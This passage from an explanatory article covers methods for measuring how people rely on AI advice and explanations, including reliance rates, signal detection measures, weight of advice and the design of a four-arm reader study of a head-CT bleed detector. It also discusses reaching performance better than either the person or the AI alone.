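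An explanation that makes advice more persuasive will tend to raise RAIR and lower RSR. Whether accuracy improves depends on how often each kind of case comes up. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula for the accuracy of people who receive AI advice. Let *p* be the share of all cases in which the person is first wrong and the AI right, and *q* the share in which the person is first right and the AI wrong. In terms of RAIR and RSR, the formula is:

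accuracy = share of cases where both are right + *p* × RAIR + *q* × RSR

It assumes that people never change an answer that matches the AI's, which was true of all but six of the physicians' decisions in which both were right. Now suppose an explanation raises RAIR by *a* and lowers RSR by *b*. The first term stays the same, the second grows by *p* × *a* and the third shrinks by *q* × *b*. The explanation therefore improves accuracy only if:

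*p* × *a* > *q* × *b*

Among the physicians, *p* was 23.2% and *q* was 6.5%. For every point an explanation added to their RAIR, it could have lowered their RSR by up to 3.6 points without reducing accuracy. Even if apparent support had caused the whole difference in both rates, moving every case from "no support" to "support" would have raised accuracy by about six points. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to deepfake videos. There *p* was 21% and *q* was 13%, so each point gained in RAIR would offset a loss of only 1.6 points in RSR.

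The same explanation can help one person and harm another, even if it changes their RAIR and RSR by the same amount. The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 cases. The AI is right in 800 of them, and its mistakes are unrelated to the person's. The explanation raises RAIR by 10 points and lowers RSR by 15.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 50% | 90% |
| Cases where the person is first wrong and the AI right | 400 | 80 |
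| Cases where the person is first right and the AI wrong | 100 | 180 |
| Right answers gained through higher RAIR | 40 | 8 |
| Right answers lost through lower RSR | 15 | 27 |
| Net effect | +25 | −19 |

The expert loses because they make few mistakes for the AI to correct and have many right answers that it could lead them to change. *p* minus *q* always equals the AI's accuracy minus the person's. For anyone more accurate than the AI, *q* is therefore the larger share, and an explanation has to raise RAIR by more than it lowers RSR to improve their accuracy. In practice, people and AI systems often get the same hard cases wrong, which reduces both shares by the same amount and sharpens the contrast. If their errors in the example overlapped as much as possible, the novice would gain 30 right answers and lose none, while the expert would lose 15 and gain none.

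The inequality treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the AI's errors are mostly missed bleeds and the person's are mostly false alarms, a hospital may want to multiply *q* × *b* by some factor before comparing.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, a 2024 experiment, found what looks like a real trade-off. People who saw explanations with similar examples had a RAIR 0.3% to 32.9% higher than people who saw only feature-based explanations, but an RSR 1.0% to 24.6% lower than people who saw no explanation. These ranges are too wide to tell which effect was larger, and the comparison groups differ, so we can't use the figures directly in the inequality.

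### Judging the advice or just agreeing more

In the invented example of 100 head scans, accuracy rose only because the doctors agreed with the AI more often, whether or not it was right. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, imagine two explanations that both raise accuracy from 50% to 60% when the AI is right 70% of the time. With the first, people follow only 30 of 100 recommendations, all of them correct, and reject all 30 incorrect ones along with 40 correct ones. With the second, people follow 90 recommendations, including all 30 incorrect ones, and reject ten correct ones. The two explanations would look equally good in a study that reported only accuracy.

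Signal detection theory offers a way to separate better judgement of the advice from a greater readiness to follow it. Psychologists developed it to study how people pick out a signal from noise, such as a faint tone in static. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it for studying how people detect an AI's inaccurate or unfair outputs. Berger and colleagues apply it to cases where the person and the AI disagree. The hit rate *H* is how often people take correct opposing advice, which is RAIR. The false-alarm rate *F* is how often they take incorrect opposing advice, which is 100% minus RSR. The two measures are:

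discrimination: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

bias: *c* = −½ × (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. If people take correct and incorrect advice equally often, *d′* is 0. A positive *c* means they tend to reject opposing advice, whether or not it is correct, and a negative *c* means they tend to accept it.

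Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows why this is useful. They asked 200 people online to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. Half the participants also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the AI. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half. Highlights raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9% but did not significantly change RSR, which was 71.9% without them and 69.5% with them.

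Without highlights, people rejected opposing advice about 70% of the time when it was correct and 72% of the time when it was incorrect, so they tended to keep their own answers whether or not the advice was correct. Schemmer and colleagues nevertheless took the RSR of 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise incorrect advice. To judge discernment, we need to compare RSR with RAIR. If the two add up to 100%, people are switching at the same rate whether the advice is correct or not.

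The table applies the two formulas to the pooled percentages from each study.

| Decisions | Took correct opposing advice | Took incorrect opposing advice | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews, no highlights | 30% | 28% | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| Hotel reviews, with highlights | 39% | 31% | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Berger and colleagues' ten datasets | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Physicians, all decisions | 64% | 35% | 0.74 | 0.00 |
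| Physicians, no extract seemed to support CORA | 34% | 8% | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Physicians, at least one extract did | 77% | 65% | 0.34 | −0.56 |

The highlights seem to have made people slightly better at telling right advice from wrong and slightly more willing to switch. The first effect depends on RSR having hardly changed, but the data are also compatible with a fall of about ten points, which would mean that people had simply switched more often. The physicians' bias changed a lot when a citation seemed supportive, from mostly rejecting opposing advice to mostly accepting it. They also seem to have been worse at telling right advice from wrong in those cases, but this result depends on a few decisions. If two more of the 25 decisions behind the 8% had gone the other way, the *d′* of 0.99 would have been 0.58.

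Other evidence points more to bias than to discrimination. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a 2026 experiment, found that written explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode incorrect advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, and the effect of explanations on whether people followed the advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. The paper warns against reading the higher score as a sign that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern in either discrimination or bias across 16 conditions with explanations in four of their datasets.

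Researchers can also apply signal detection to the task itself, which changes what the results mean because the signal is then whatever the person is looking for rather than the correctness of the AI's advice. In Benk and Miller (2026), *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, 290 people judged whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, and the AI's advice was right 70% of the time. Accuracy and discrimination did not differ significantly between groups, but people with a recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was there. Compared with no AI, *c* fell by 0.19 with a bare recommendation and by 0.34 with a recommendation plus an explanation and uncertainty cues. The paper reports no direct test of the difference between those two groups, so the extra shift may not be due to the explanation.

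This version suits medical trials, which often report how many sick and healthy patients doctors classified correctly but not how often the doctors followed the AI. In the qER trial of head scans, for example, readers' *d′* barely changed (1.96 without the tool and 2.07 with it), while *c* fell from 0.03 to −0.23. The tool seems to have increased readers' willingness to call a scan abnormal more than their ability to tell abnormal scans from normal ones.

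Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible to the shift as novices, but their participants were lay people. They base this conclusion on the finding that participants who knew more about the task discriminated better but had a similar *c*. To show that experts are equally susceptible, a study would have to test whether the recommendation shifts experts' *c* by the same amount as novices'.

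### Combining everything in one score

A hospital or regulator might prefer a single number for reliance. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) proposes one and applies it to experiments in six diagnostic settings: knee MRI, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and three kinds of endoscopy. More than 300 medical professionals gave a first diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and gave a final diagnosis, rating their confidence both times. In most settings, the researchers set the AI to be right about 80% of the time.

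The appropriate reliance score is the share of all decisions that count as successes. A decision counts if the doctor switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one, kept a right answer when the AI was wrong, or reached the right answer when both the AI and the doctor's first answer were wrong. If the doctor and the AI agreed on the right answer throughout, the decision counts only if the doctor's confidence rose. If the doctor's first answer, the AI's answer and the doctor's final answer were all wrong, it counts only if the doctor's confidence fell.

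The pooled score was 28%, and individual scores ranged from 17% for heart tracings to 39% for spinal X-rays. Cabitza and colleagues rate scores between 20% and 30% as poor. The confidence rule makes this result look worse than it is. If a doctor is already right and completely sure, a correct AI can't make them more confident, so the decision counts as a failure.

The rule can greatly affect the score. With the same answers in all 736 decisions, the physicians would have scored 19% if nobody's confidence had changed and 89% if everyone's had moved in the right direction. A doctor's confidence is worth measuring, but a score that combines it with decisions can't show which of the two needs to improve.

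The paper also gives inconsistent figures for some of its other results. The abstract says AI advice raised accuracy by 2 percentage points, but the text gives a pooled gain of 3.5 points. The paper reports two biases on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means doctors made the error about as often as they avoided it. Automation bias, the tendency to give up a right answer for incorrect advice, is −1.83 in the text and −1.50 in the table. Self-anchoring bias, the tendency to keep a wrong answer despite correct advice, is 0.56 in the text and 0.70 in the table. The 28% figure is the same in the text and the table.

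The discrepancies don't change the direction of the results. Either pair of bias figures implies that doctors took correct opposing advice about a third of the time and kept a right answer against incorrect advice at least about four times in five. These rates are close to the 34% and 80% in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, some of which also involved doctors. The physicians who used CORA changed their minds far more readily. The citations may have persuaded them, or having to rate each extract may have made them take the advice more seriously. They were also answering written questions rather than reading images.

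### Numerical judgements

Some judgements are numbers, such as the percentage of cells in a tissue sample that are cancerous. People can then move part of the way towards the AI's answer, and the eight patterns don't capture this. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight of advice is 0.5. The weight is 0 if the pathologist ignores the advice, 1 if they adopt it fully, negative if they move away from it and above 1 if they overshoot it.

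The weight of advice is undefined when the AI's estimate equals the pathologist's first estimate, because the formula then divides by zero. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that it is also unstable when the two estimates are close. If the first estimate is 40%, the AI's is 41% and the final one is 45%, the weight of advice is 5, although the pathologist's estimate changed by only five percentage points. Many researchers set values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can distort the average and hide how strongly the advice influenced people.

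An alternative measure divides the distance the person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance left to the AI's estimate. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it ignores direction. If the pathologist in the example had gone from 40% to 20%, away from the AI's 60%, the result would be 0.33, the same as for someone who moved a third of the way towards the AI.

Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then with an AI at least two weeks later. They fitted a statistical model that predicted each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's, rather than averaging individual weights. The AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own. Time pressure increased the AI's influence, but the expert's own estimate still counted for slightly more.

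None of this shows whether the influence was good. A weight of 0.5 helps if the AI is closer to the truth than the first estimate and usually harms if it is further away, so researchers need to report the two kinds of case separately here too. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts gave up a correct estimate because of an incorrect one from the AI in about 7% of cases. That figure is not comparable with an RSR, which is calculated only from cases in which this could have happened. Among the physicians, incorrect advice displaced a right answer in 17 decisions, which were 2% of all their decisions but 35% of those in which it could have happened.

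## How should a study be designed to isolate what the explanation adds?

RAIR and RSR describe how people respond to advice, but isolating what an explanation adds requires a comparison with the same advice given without it. Suppose a hospital is considering a detector that labels each head CT "bleed" or "no bleed" and adds a heatmap. The hospital wants to know whether the heatmap improves diagnoses by specialist radiologists and by trainees. It recruits 20 of each and asks a panel of neuroradiologists for the reference answers.

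### Four arms

An arm is the set of readings done under one condition. In this invented study, each reader interprets 50 scans in each of four arms: without AI, with the AI's label alone, with the AI's label and heatmap, and with the AI's label and a meaningless heatmap.

| Comparison | What the difference estimates |
|---|---|
| AI alone minus no AI | Effect of the advice |
| AI with explanation minus no AI | Effect of the whole tool |
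| AI with explanation minus AI alone | Incremental effect of the explanation |
| AI with explanation minus AI with meaningless explanation | Effect of what the heatmap shows |
| AI with meaningless explanation minus AI alone | Effect of having any heatmap at all |

Without an arm in which readers see only the AI's label, the hospital can't estimate what the explanation adds. Say readers are right on 75% of scans without AI, 84% with the label, and 82% with the label and heatmap. A study without the middle arm would report a seven-point gain for "explainable AI", although the heatmap made readers two points worse. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a real case from an experiment that imitated matching conference papers to reviewers. Most participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods found them helpful, but this group made worse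 decisions than participants who saw only the model's score.

The no-AI arm shows whether the advice helps at all and how well readers do on their own. The difference between this arm and the AI-alone arm also includes the effect of expecting an AI's help. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), people who believed they had an AI's help did better and responded faster, even though the AI was fake and the researchers had told them to expect it to perform poorly. Expectations matter less when measuring the heatmap's effect, because readers in all three AI arms know they have an AI.

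The meaningless heatmap serves as a placebo, since readers may follow a label more readily just because something technical-looking accompanies it. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people tried to detect deceptive texts with the help of an AI's predictions. Highlighting random words significantly increased their trust in those predictions, although real highlights increased it more. Researchers have also given fraud analysts random and irrelevant explanations. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes one experiment in which meaningless explanations greatly increased agreement with an AI, and another in which they increased trust only when people thought a human had written them.

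A good placebo is hard to make. The hospital could use the heatmap from another scan with the same label, so that the colours and the size of the warm area look normal. But if the warm area falls outside the skull, readers will notice and may start to distrust the labels too. The real heatmap would then seem helpful only because the placebo made readers perform worse. Comparing both heatmaps with the AI-alone arm would reveal this.

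### Who reads which scans

In a between-person design, each reader works in only one arm, so nothing carries over from one arm to another. But with 40 readers, each of the four arms would have only five specialists and five trainees, and one unusually good trainee could change the result. In a within-person design, each reader works in all four arms, so differences in skill between readers largely cancel out.

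Readers may remember the scans if they see the same 50 in every arm, so researchers leave a washout period between sessions, such as the two weeks or more in the experiment with tumour-cell estimates. A washout lets readers forget the scans, but they may still remember what they learned about the detector. Their reading can also improve with practice. If everyone reads unaided first and with the tool later, as in the qER trial, that improvement is counted as an effect of the AI, so the hospital should randomise the order of the arms.

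The study could also avoid repeats by splitting 200 scans into four sets of equal difficulty. The first reader would see set A without AI, set B with labels, and so on, and the next reader would get a different pairing of sets and arms. Every scan would then appear in every arm, but no reader would see the same scan twice.

Even so, a reader who has noticed that a heatmap was meaningless may be suspicious of the real ones in the next session. To check for this, the hospital can compare the arms using only each reader's first session. That comparison is less precise, but no earlier session can have affected it.

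### Asking for a first answer

Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they examined asked participants for an answer before showing them the advice, as RAIR and RSR require. But answering first can change how people use the advice.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it matters when people see an AI's assessments. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessments from the start, and the other eight saw them only after giving provisional answers. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. The second group made only 70 changes in 10,560 assessments and revised about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's.

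Fogliato and colleagues also split the results by whether the AI was right, for the findings on which they expected radiologists to disagree least.

| | AI shown from the start | Provisional answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was correct | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was incorrect | 62% | 66% |

We would expect this pattern if giving an early answer makes people less responsive to both correct and incorrect advice. The evidence is weak, because the four-point difference for incorrect advice is smaller than its standard error. People also don't always keep their first answers. The physicians who used CORA switched in 58% of the cases in which exactly one of the two was right.

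*First Impressions* (2026) found a similar effect of order outside medicine. AI summaries of customer reviews influenced people most when they came before the reviews. When people read the reviews first, the summary often didn't change their opinion. In *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), researchers hid an AI's assessment from ophthalmologists until they had looked at the images, to reduce its influence. Asking for a first answer is therefore an intervention as well as a measurement, and a study that does so may underestimate both the good and the harm that a heatmap would do in a clinic where it appears immediately.

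The hospital should use the order it plans to use in practice. If the detector will flag scans before anyone opens them, readers should see its label from the start. The no-AI arm can show how often each group is right unaided. To calculate RAIR and RSR as well, the hospital could have readers assess the same scans without AI in a separate session some weeks earlier. But readers sometimes change their answers between sessions even without AI, and these changes would look like responses to it. A second unaided reading of some scans would show how common such changes are.

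Researchers may also want to make sure that participants read the explanation. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) required participants to select the features that the AI had highlighted before giving a final answer. Such a check is useful for testing whether an explanation can help people who study it, but less useful for learning whether it helps busy doctors, who can ignore a heatmap.

### Practice with feedback

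A practice session with feedback can teach readers who have never used the detector what its heatmaps usually look like and how often it is wrong. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) gave participants 15 practice questions, showing them the correct answers after every five, and then 15 test questions without feedback.

Practice affects how much readers trust the detector, so the practice scans should have the same error rate as the test scans. Readers will be wary of the detector in the test if it was wrong on half of the practice scans, and they may trust it too much if it was never wrong. Feedback during practice may also teach trainees to read scans better, so all readers should get the same amount of practice before they start any arm. Feedback during the test would let readers keep learning, which would give later arms an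 advantage. However, a study without practice measures how people react to a new tool, which may differ from how they use it after a month.

### Ten mistakes per reader

The detector is wrong on 20% of the scans in the study, so each reader sees ten incorrect labels in each arm of 50 scans. Only the scans that the reader would have got right unaided can reveal harm. Suppose a specialist would get seven of the ten right unaided and a trainee five. If the heatmap lowers the share of those scans that specialists still get right from 80% to 70%, the average specialist gets 4.9 of the seven right instead of 5.6, a difference of less than one scan.

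Benefits are also hard to detect. Among the 40 scans with correct labels, a specialist who would get 90% right unaided leaves the AI only four mistakes to correct, while a trainee who would get 75% right leaves ten.

Twenty specialists together provide 140 decisions per arm that could reveal harm, but these decisions are not independent. A cautious specialist is cautious on every scan, and a scan that fools one specialist tends to fool others. If *R* readers make *N* decisions about *C* scans, the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent decisions that would give the same precision, is approximately:

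effective sample = 1 ÷ (*r*/*R* + *s*/*C* + (1 − *r* − *s*)/*N*)

Here *r* is the share of the variation that comes from differences between readers, and *s* is the share from differences between scans. The table uses assumed values of 10% for *r* and 20% for *s*.

| Specialists | Scans with incorrect labels per arm | Decisions that could reveal harm | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10, all read by everyone | 140 | 33 |
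| 40 | 10, all read by everyone | 280 | 40 |
| 20 | 20, all read by everyone | 280 | 57 |
| 20 | 40, each read by a quarter of the specialists | 140 | 67 |

In the first row, an observed rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way, compared with 7 points if the decisions were independent. Adding specialists soon stops helping, because ten scans would never give more information than 50 independent decisions, however many specialists read them. The design in the last row uses 200 different scans, which doubles the effective sample without giving any specialist more to read.

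These figures apply to the rate in a single arm. A comparison between arms that use the same scans can be more precise, because a scan that is hard for everyone is hard in both arms. But a heatmap may help on one scan and mislead on another, and this variation doesn't cancel out, so the study still needs many scans. Fogliato and colleagues collected about 25,000 assessments from their 19 radiologists. Before analysing the data, they estimated only about a 60% chance of detecting a one-point difference in agreement with the AI.

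With 40 readers, the invented study would still be larger than most. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed 82 user studies of AI explanations in healthcare and found an average of 34.5 participants. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 participants or fewer, and only six of those 21 listed this as a limitation. They recommend that researchers who can recruit only a few doctors interview them in depth instead of running an underpowered experiment.

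Twenty-five of the studies included people with different levels of knowledge and experience, but only five of these examined whether the differences affected the results. Four other studies in the review examined the effect of experience. Researchers did not specify participants' knowledge of AI for 102 of the 116 groups they studied. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues advise researchers to report results separately for each level of experience.

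### A model for readers, scans and expertise

A common way to analyse such data is logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a right answer. To compare the AI-alone arm with the explanation arm, the hospital could fit this model:

log odds of a right answer = *b*₀ + *b*₁*E* + *b*₂*W* + *b*₃*S* + *b*₄*EW* + *b*₅*ES* + *b*₆*WS* + *b*₇*EWS* + *reader* + *scan*

*E* is 1 if the reader saw the heatmap, *W* is 1 if the label was wrong, and *S* is 1 if the reader is a specialist. Otherwise they are 0. The last two terms are random effects, which allow for the fact that some readers are better than others and some scans are harder. They are "crossed" because each reader sees many scans and each scan has many readers. The effect of the heatmap in each situation is a sum of coefficients:

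| | Correct label | Incorrect label |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees | *b*₁ | *b*₁ + *b*₄ |
| Specialists | *b*₁ + *b*₅ | *b*₁ + *b*₄ + *b*₅ + *b*₇ |

If the heatmap simply makes trainees follow the AI more, *b*₁ will be positive and *b*₁ + *b*₄ negative. The three-way interaction, *b*₇, measures how much the gap between the heatmap's effects on correct and incorrect labels differs between specialists and trainees. The model should also let the heatmap's effect vary across readers and scans, because otherwise it will usually understate the uncertainty in that effect.

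Estimating how much the heatmap's effect differs between two equal groups takes about four times as many decisions as estimating its average effect with the same precision. A study of this size may therefore estimate the interaction *b*₇ only imprecisely, so the hospital should look at all four effects with their confidence intervals instead of relying on one test.

The results also depend on whether the effect is measured in odds or percentage points. If the heatmap multiplies the odds of a right answer by 1.5, a trainee who was right 50% of the time goes to 60%, while a specialist who was right 90% of the time goes to 93%. The model would show no interaction, although the trainee gained about three times as many percentage points. Researchers should convert the coefficients back into percentages.

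Radiologists often use another approach, multi-reader multi-case analysis. In the standard version, every reader assesses every scan under each study condition and rates how likely a bleed is. Researchers calculate how well each reader's ratings separate scans with bleeds from scans without, and compare the averages between conditions. The analysis treats both readers and scans as samples from larger populations, so the conclusion can extend to other doctors and patients. But like sensitivity and specificity, it normally divides scans by whether the patient has a bleed. The hospital would need separate analyses for correct and incorrect labels, and the one for incorrect labels would again have few scans.

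Many analyses account for clustering by participant or by case, but not both. Fogliato and colleagues estimated uncertainty by repeatedly resampling radiologists, keeping each one's readings together, which accounts for who took part but not for the choice of 40 X-rays. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used two language models as readers to judge 60 forecasts of a household's electricity use. It modelled the forecasts as a random sample but the two readers as fixed, so its results apply to those two models and not to readers in general.

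### When a difference is not significant

If accuracy on incorrectly labelled scans is 4 points lower with the heatmap, with a 95% confidence interval from a 14-point loss to a 6-point gain, the difference is not statistically significant. But the hospital can't conclude that the heatmap is harmless, because the result is compatible with a 14-point loss.

To show that two arms are practically equivalent, researchers must first decide what difference would be too small to matter. If the hospital chooses five percentage points, the confidence interval must lie between −5 and +5. With a rate of about 80%, this would take an effective sample of roughly 490 in each arm, compared with 67 in the best design in the table above, assuming independent arms and an observed difference of zero.

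*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested whether the link between people's confidence and their use of AI advice differed between two kinds of support. The ratio of the two effects was 0.94, close to no difference, but the confidence interval ran from 0.56 to 1.59, so the data could also fit a sizeable difference in either direction. The paper rightly reports "no evidence" of a difference rather than concluding that there was none.

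Lukassen and colleagues gave their language-model judges a forecast with supporting numbers and asked how large the error was. The judges were right 41.7% of the time with the numbers alone and 39.2% when they also had a written explanation. The experiment found no benefit from the explanation but couldn't rule one out, because the odds ratio of 0.83 has an interval from 0.47 to 1.48. The explanation could have roughly halved the odds of a right answer or raised them by almost half. To test whether an effect was absent, the researchers set a range of effects to treat as zero, about five percentage points either way, and required 95% of the estimated probability to fall inside it. Only 35% did when they compared the full set of information with the bare forecast.

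### From the study's error rate to the hospital's

Researchers often include extra AI mistakes or difficult cases because a representative sample would have too few. Fogliato and colleagues, for example, chose X-rays on which earlier radiologists had disagreed most. Overall accuracy in such a study says little about accuracy in practice, but researchers can reweight the results. If the heatmap changes accuracy by *c* points when the label is correct and *w* points when it is wrong, and the detector's real error rate is *e*, then:

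overall effect = (1 − *e*) × *c* + *e* × *w*

Suppose the heatmap raises accuracy by 3 points when the label is correct and lowers it by 10 when the label is wrong. At the study's error rate of 20%, the heatmap raises overall accuracy by 0.4 points. If the detector is wrong on only 5% of the hospital's scans, the gain is about 2.4 points. The heatmap would reduce overall accuracy if the error rate exceeded about 23%.

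The hospital may need more than two error rates. If the study's incorrect labels are mostly false alarms and the hospital's are mostly missed bleeds, the hospital should weight false alarms, missed bleeds, correct "bleed" labels, and correct "no bleed" labels separately. It should also weight easy and difficult scans separately if the study has a larger share of difficult scans than the hospital does.

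Reweighting assumes that readers would treat each scan the same way at the real error rate, but they may stop checking labels when the detector is wrong on one scan in twenty rather than one in five. If the heatmap lowered accuracy on incorrect labels by 25 points instead of 10, it would still raise overall accuracy by 1.6 points at a 5% error rate, but readers would catch far fewer of the detector's mistakes.

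Some evidence suggests that an AI's accuracy changes how people react to its explanations. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared three classifiers. Explanations lowered people's stated trust in the classifier that was right 97% of the time. For the one that was right 76% of the time, only low-fidelity explanations lowered trust. For the one that was right 3% of the time, explanations made no clear difference. The study measured trust through ratings, so we don't know whether people's decisions would have changed in the same way.

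The hospital can test the assumption by giving some readers a set of scans with the real error rate. But each of these readers needs 200 scans per arm to see ten incorrect labels.

### Watching readers work

The four arms can show that a heatmap harms trainees, and eye-tracking can help explain why. If a trainee misses a bleed and never looked at it, the heatmap may have drawn their attention elsewhere. If they looked at the bleed for several seconds and still called the scan clear, the heatmap or label may have influenced their judgement. Eye-tracking can also show whether readers look at the heatmap, but not whether they understand it.

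Time is easier to record. The ophthalmologists in *If I Had All the Time in the World* spent less time on images that the AI marked green, which suggests that they examined them less thoroughly. But Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, warn that time is very noisy and doesn't necessarily track how effective an explanation is. Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray whether or not they had to give a provisional answer, but the fastest took slightly more than a minute and the slowest more than six. With so much variation, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

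In a think-aloud session, readers say what they are thinking as they work. This can reveal, for instance, that they take a warm area to mean "blood here" when it only means that the area influenced the label. But talking slows people down and, as the food experiment suggested, may make them engage more with the explanation. The hospital should therefore hold these sessions separately, ideally before the main study, when it can still fix a confusing display. Interviewing readers afterwards doesn't interfere with their readings, though they may not remember or know what influenced them. Interviews were by far the most common qualitative method in the 82 healthcare studies.

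### Planning and reporting

With four arms, two groups of readers and two kinds of label, the hospital could make dozens of comparisons, and some would look significant by chance. Preregistration means publishing the main comparison, sample size and analysis before collecting data. The main comparison could be accuracy with the heatmap minus accuracy with the label alone, calculated separately for correct and incorrect labels. Other analyses are worthwhile if researchers identify them as exploratory. Fogliato and colleagues planned their main analyses in advance. In a later analysis, which they identified as post hoc, they found that the effect of showing the AI first came mostly from findings that were not medically urgent.

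Preregistration also forces researchers to choose which outcome matters most. Only 23 of the 82 healthcare studies measured how well people did the task, while about 30 measured trust.

Reporting guidelines list what a paper should report. DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, covers early studies of AI decision support in live clinical use. Its items include who the users were, how they learned to use the system, how often they agreed with it and what errors occurred. CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials. The hospital's study would take place away from patients, so neither guideline fits it exactly, but many of the items still apply. Following a guideline doesn't make a design sound, because even a fully reported trial can't show what the explanation added if it has no AI-alone arm.

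### Simulated users

If a hospital has ten possible explanations but only enough readers to test two, simulated users can help it choose which two to test. Chen and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on the information that participants would see and tested whether it could learn the right answers. If the model can't, the explanation probably doesn't contain the necessary information.

In one test, the question was whether a model's output would rise if a particular input increased. Chen and colleagues then recruited 20 people for each condition.

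| Information | Simulated user (16 training examples) | People |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| Generalised additive model (GAM) | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| No explanation | 55.6% | 48.6% |

The simulation identified the only explanation that helped people, but it greatly overestimated how well they would do with it. It was also not designed to imitate human biases, so it can show that a heatmap contains useful information, but not that a trainee will accept a wrong label because the heatmap looks convincing. Chen and Talwalkar report that results from simulated users also matched the negative result of a study with fraud analysts. They recommend using simulated users to choose which explanations to test, not to replace the test.

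*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users with explicit assumptions about learning and memory, including a limit on how much information they could handle. The simulations predicted that faithfulness would matter for forward simulation and for checking whether an AI had used a forbidden input. For "what if" questions, they predicted that giving similar cases similar explanations would matter more. A study with people confirmed these predictions. The simulated users matched the best-performing people most closely, so they may be a poor guide to how struggling novices behave.

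Researchers now also use language models to simulate participants. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes work in which GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments had correlations of 0.85 to 0.94 with the real effects. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) cautions that language models may get the direction of an effect right but not its size.

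*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on explanations. In it, 14 models took part in adapted versions of five earlier human studies. The correlation between the models' ranking of the conditions and the human ranking averaged 0.65 overall and 0.67 for the study of reliance on AI advice, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

The result for reliance is weaker than it looks. That study ranked only three conditions: no AI, AI with a feature attribution, and AI with similar examples. Nine of the 14 models scored 0.5, but a random ordering of three conditions scores 0.5 or higher half the time. No condition gave AI advice without an explanation, so the test couldn't isolate the effect of either explanation. It also ranked the conditions by overall accuracy, without separating correct from incorrect advice. In a second reliance task,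 with text, the models were already so accurate unaided that advice could improve their accuracy only slightly. Kenny and colleagues recommend the method as a complement to user testing, and say it works best for explanations that differ greatly from one another.

Language models may be more useful for finding faults in the study itself. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a tool that generates 50 simulated participants with different backgrounds and shows researchers how each one interpreted the questions. The hospital could use a similar tool to check whether "How likely is a bleed?" could be read as asking about either a new bleed or any bleed and, if so, reword the question before 40 doctors answer it.

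## Do people with AI explanations outperform the person or the AI alone?

Every arm of the hospital's study includes a radiologist, so the study can show whether a heatmap helps radiologists but not whether they outperform the detector. To test that, researchers must also score the detector's own answers on the same scans. A person and an AI achieve complementary performance if they do better together than either does alone.

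Let *L*(person), *L*(AI) and *L*(pair) be the average losses of the person without help, the AI without a person, and the two together. The loss can be the share of wrong answers, or a weighted count in which a missed bleed costs more than a false alarm. Complementary performance means:

*L*(pair) < the smaller of *L*(person) and *L*(AI)

Many studies test only whether the AI helps the person, which is a weaker result:

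*L*(pair) < *L*(person)

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call the stronger result synergy and the weaker one augmentation.

Physicians did better with CORA than on their own, but not as well as CORA alone. Their error rate was 29.2% before they saw CORA's answers and 17.4% afterward. CORA got 14 of the 16 questions right, an error rate of 12.5%.

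RAIR and RSR show where they fell short. As before, *p* is the share of cases in which only the AI is right at first, and *q* the share in which only the person is. If people never change an answer that matches the AI's, then:

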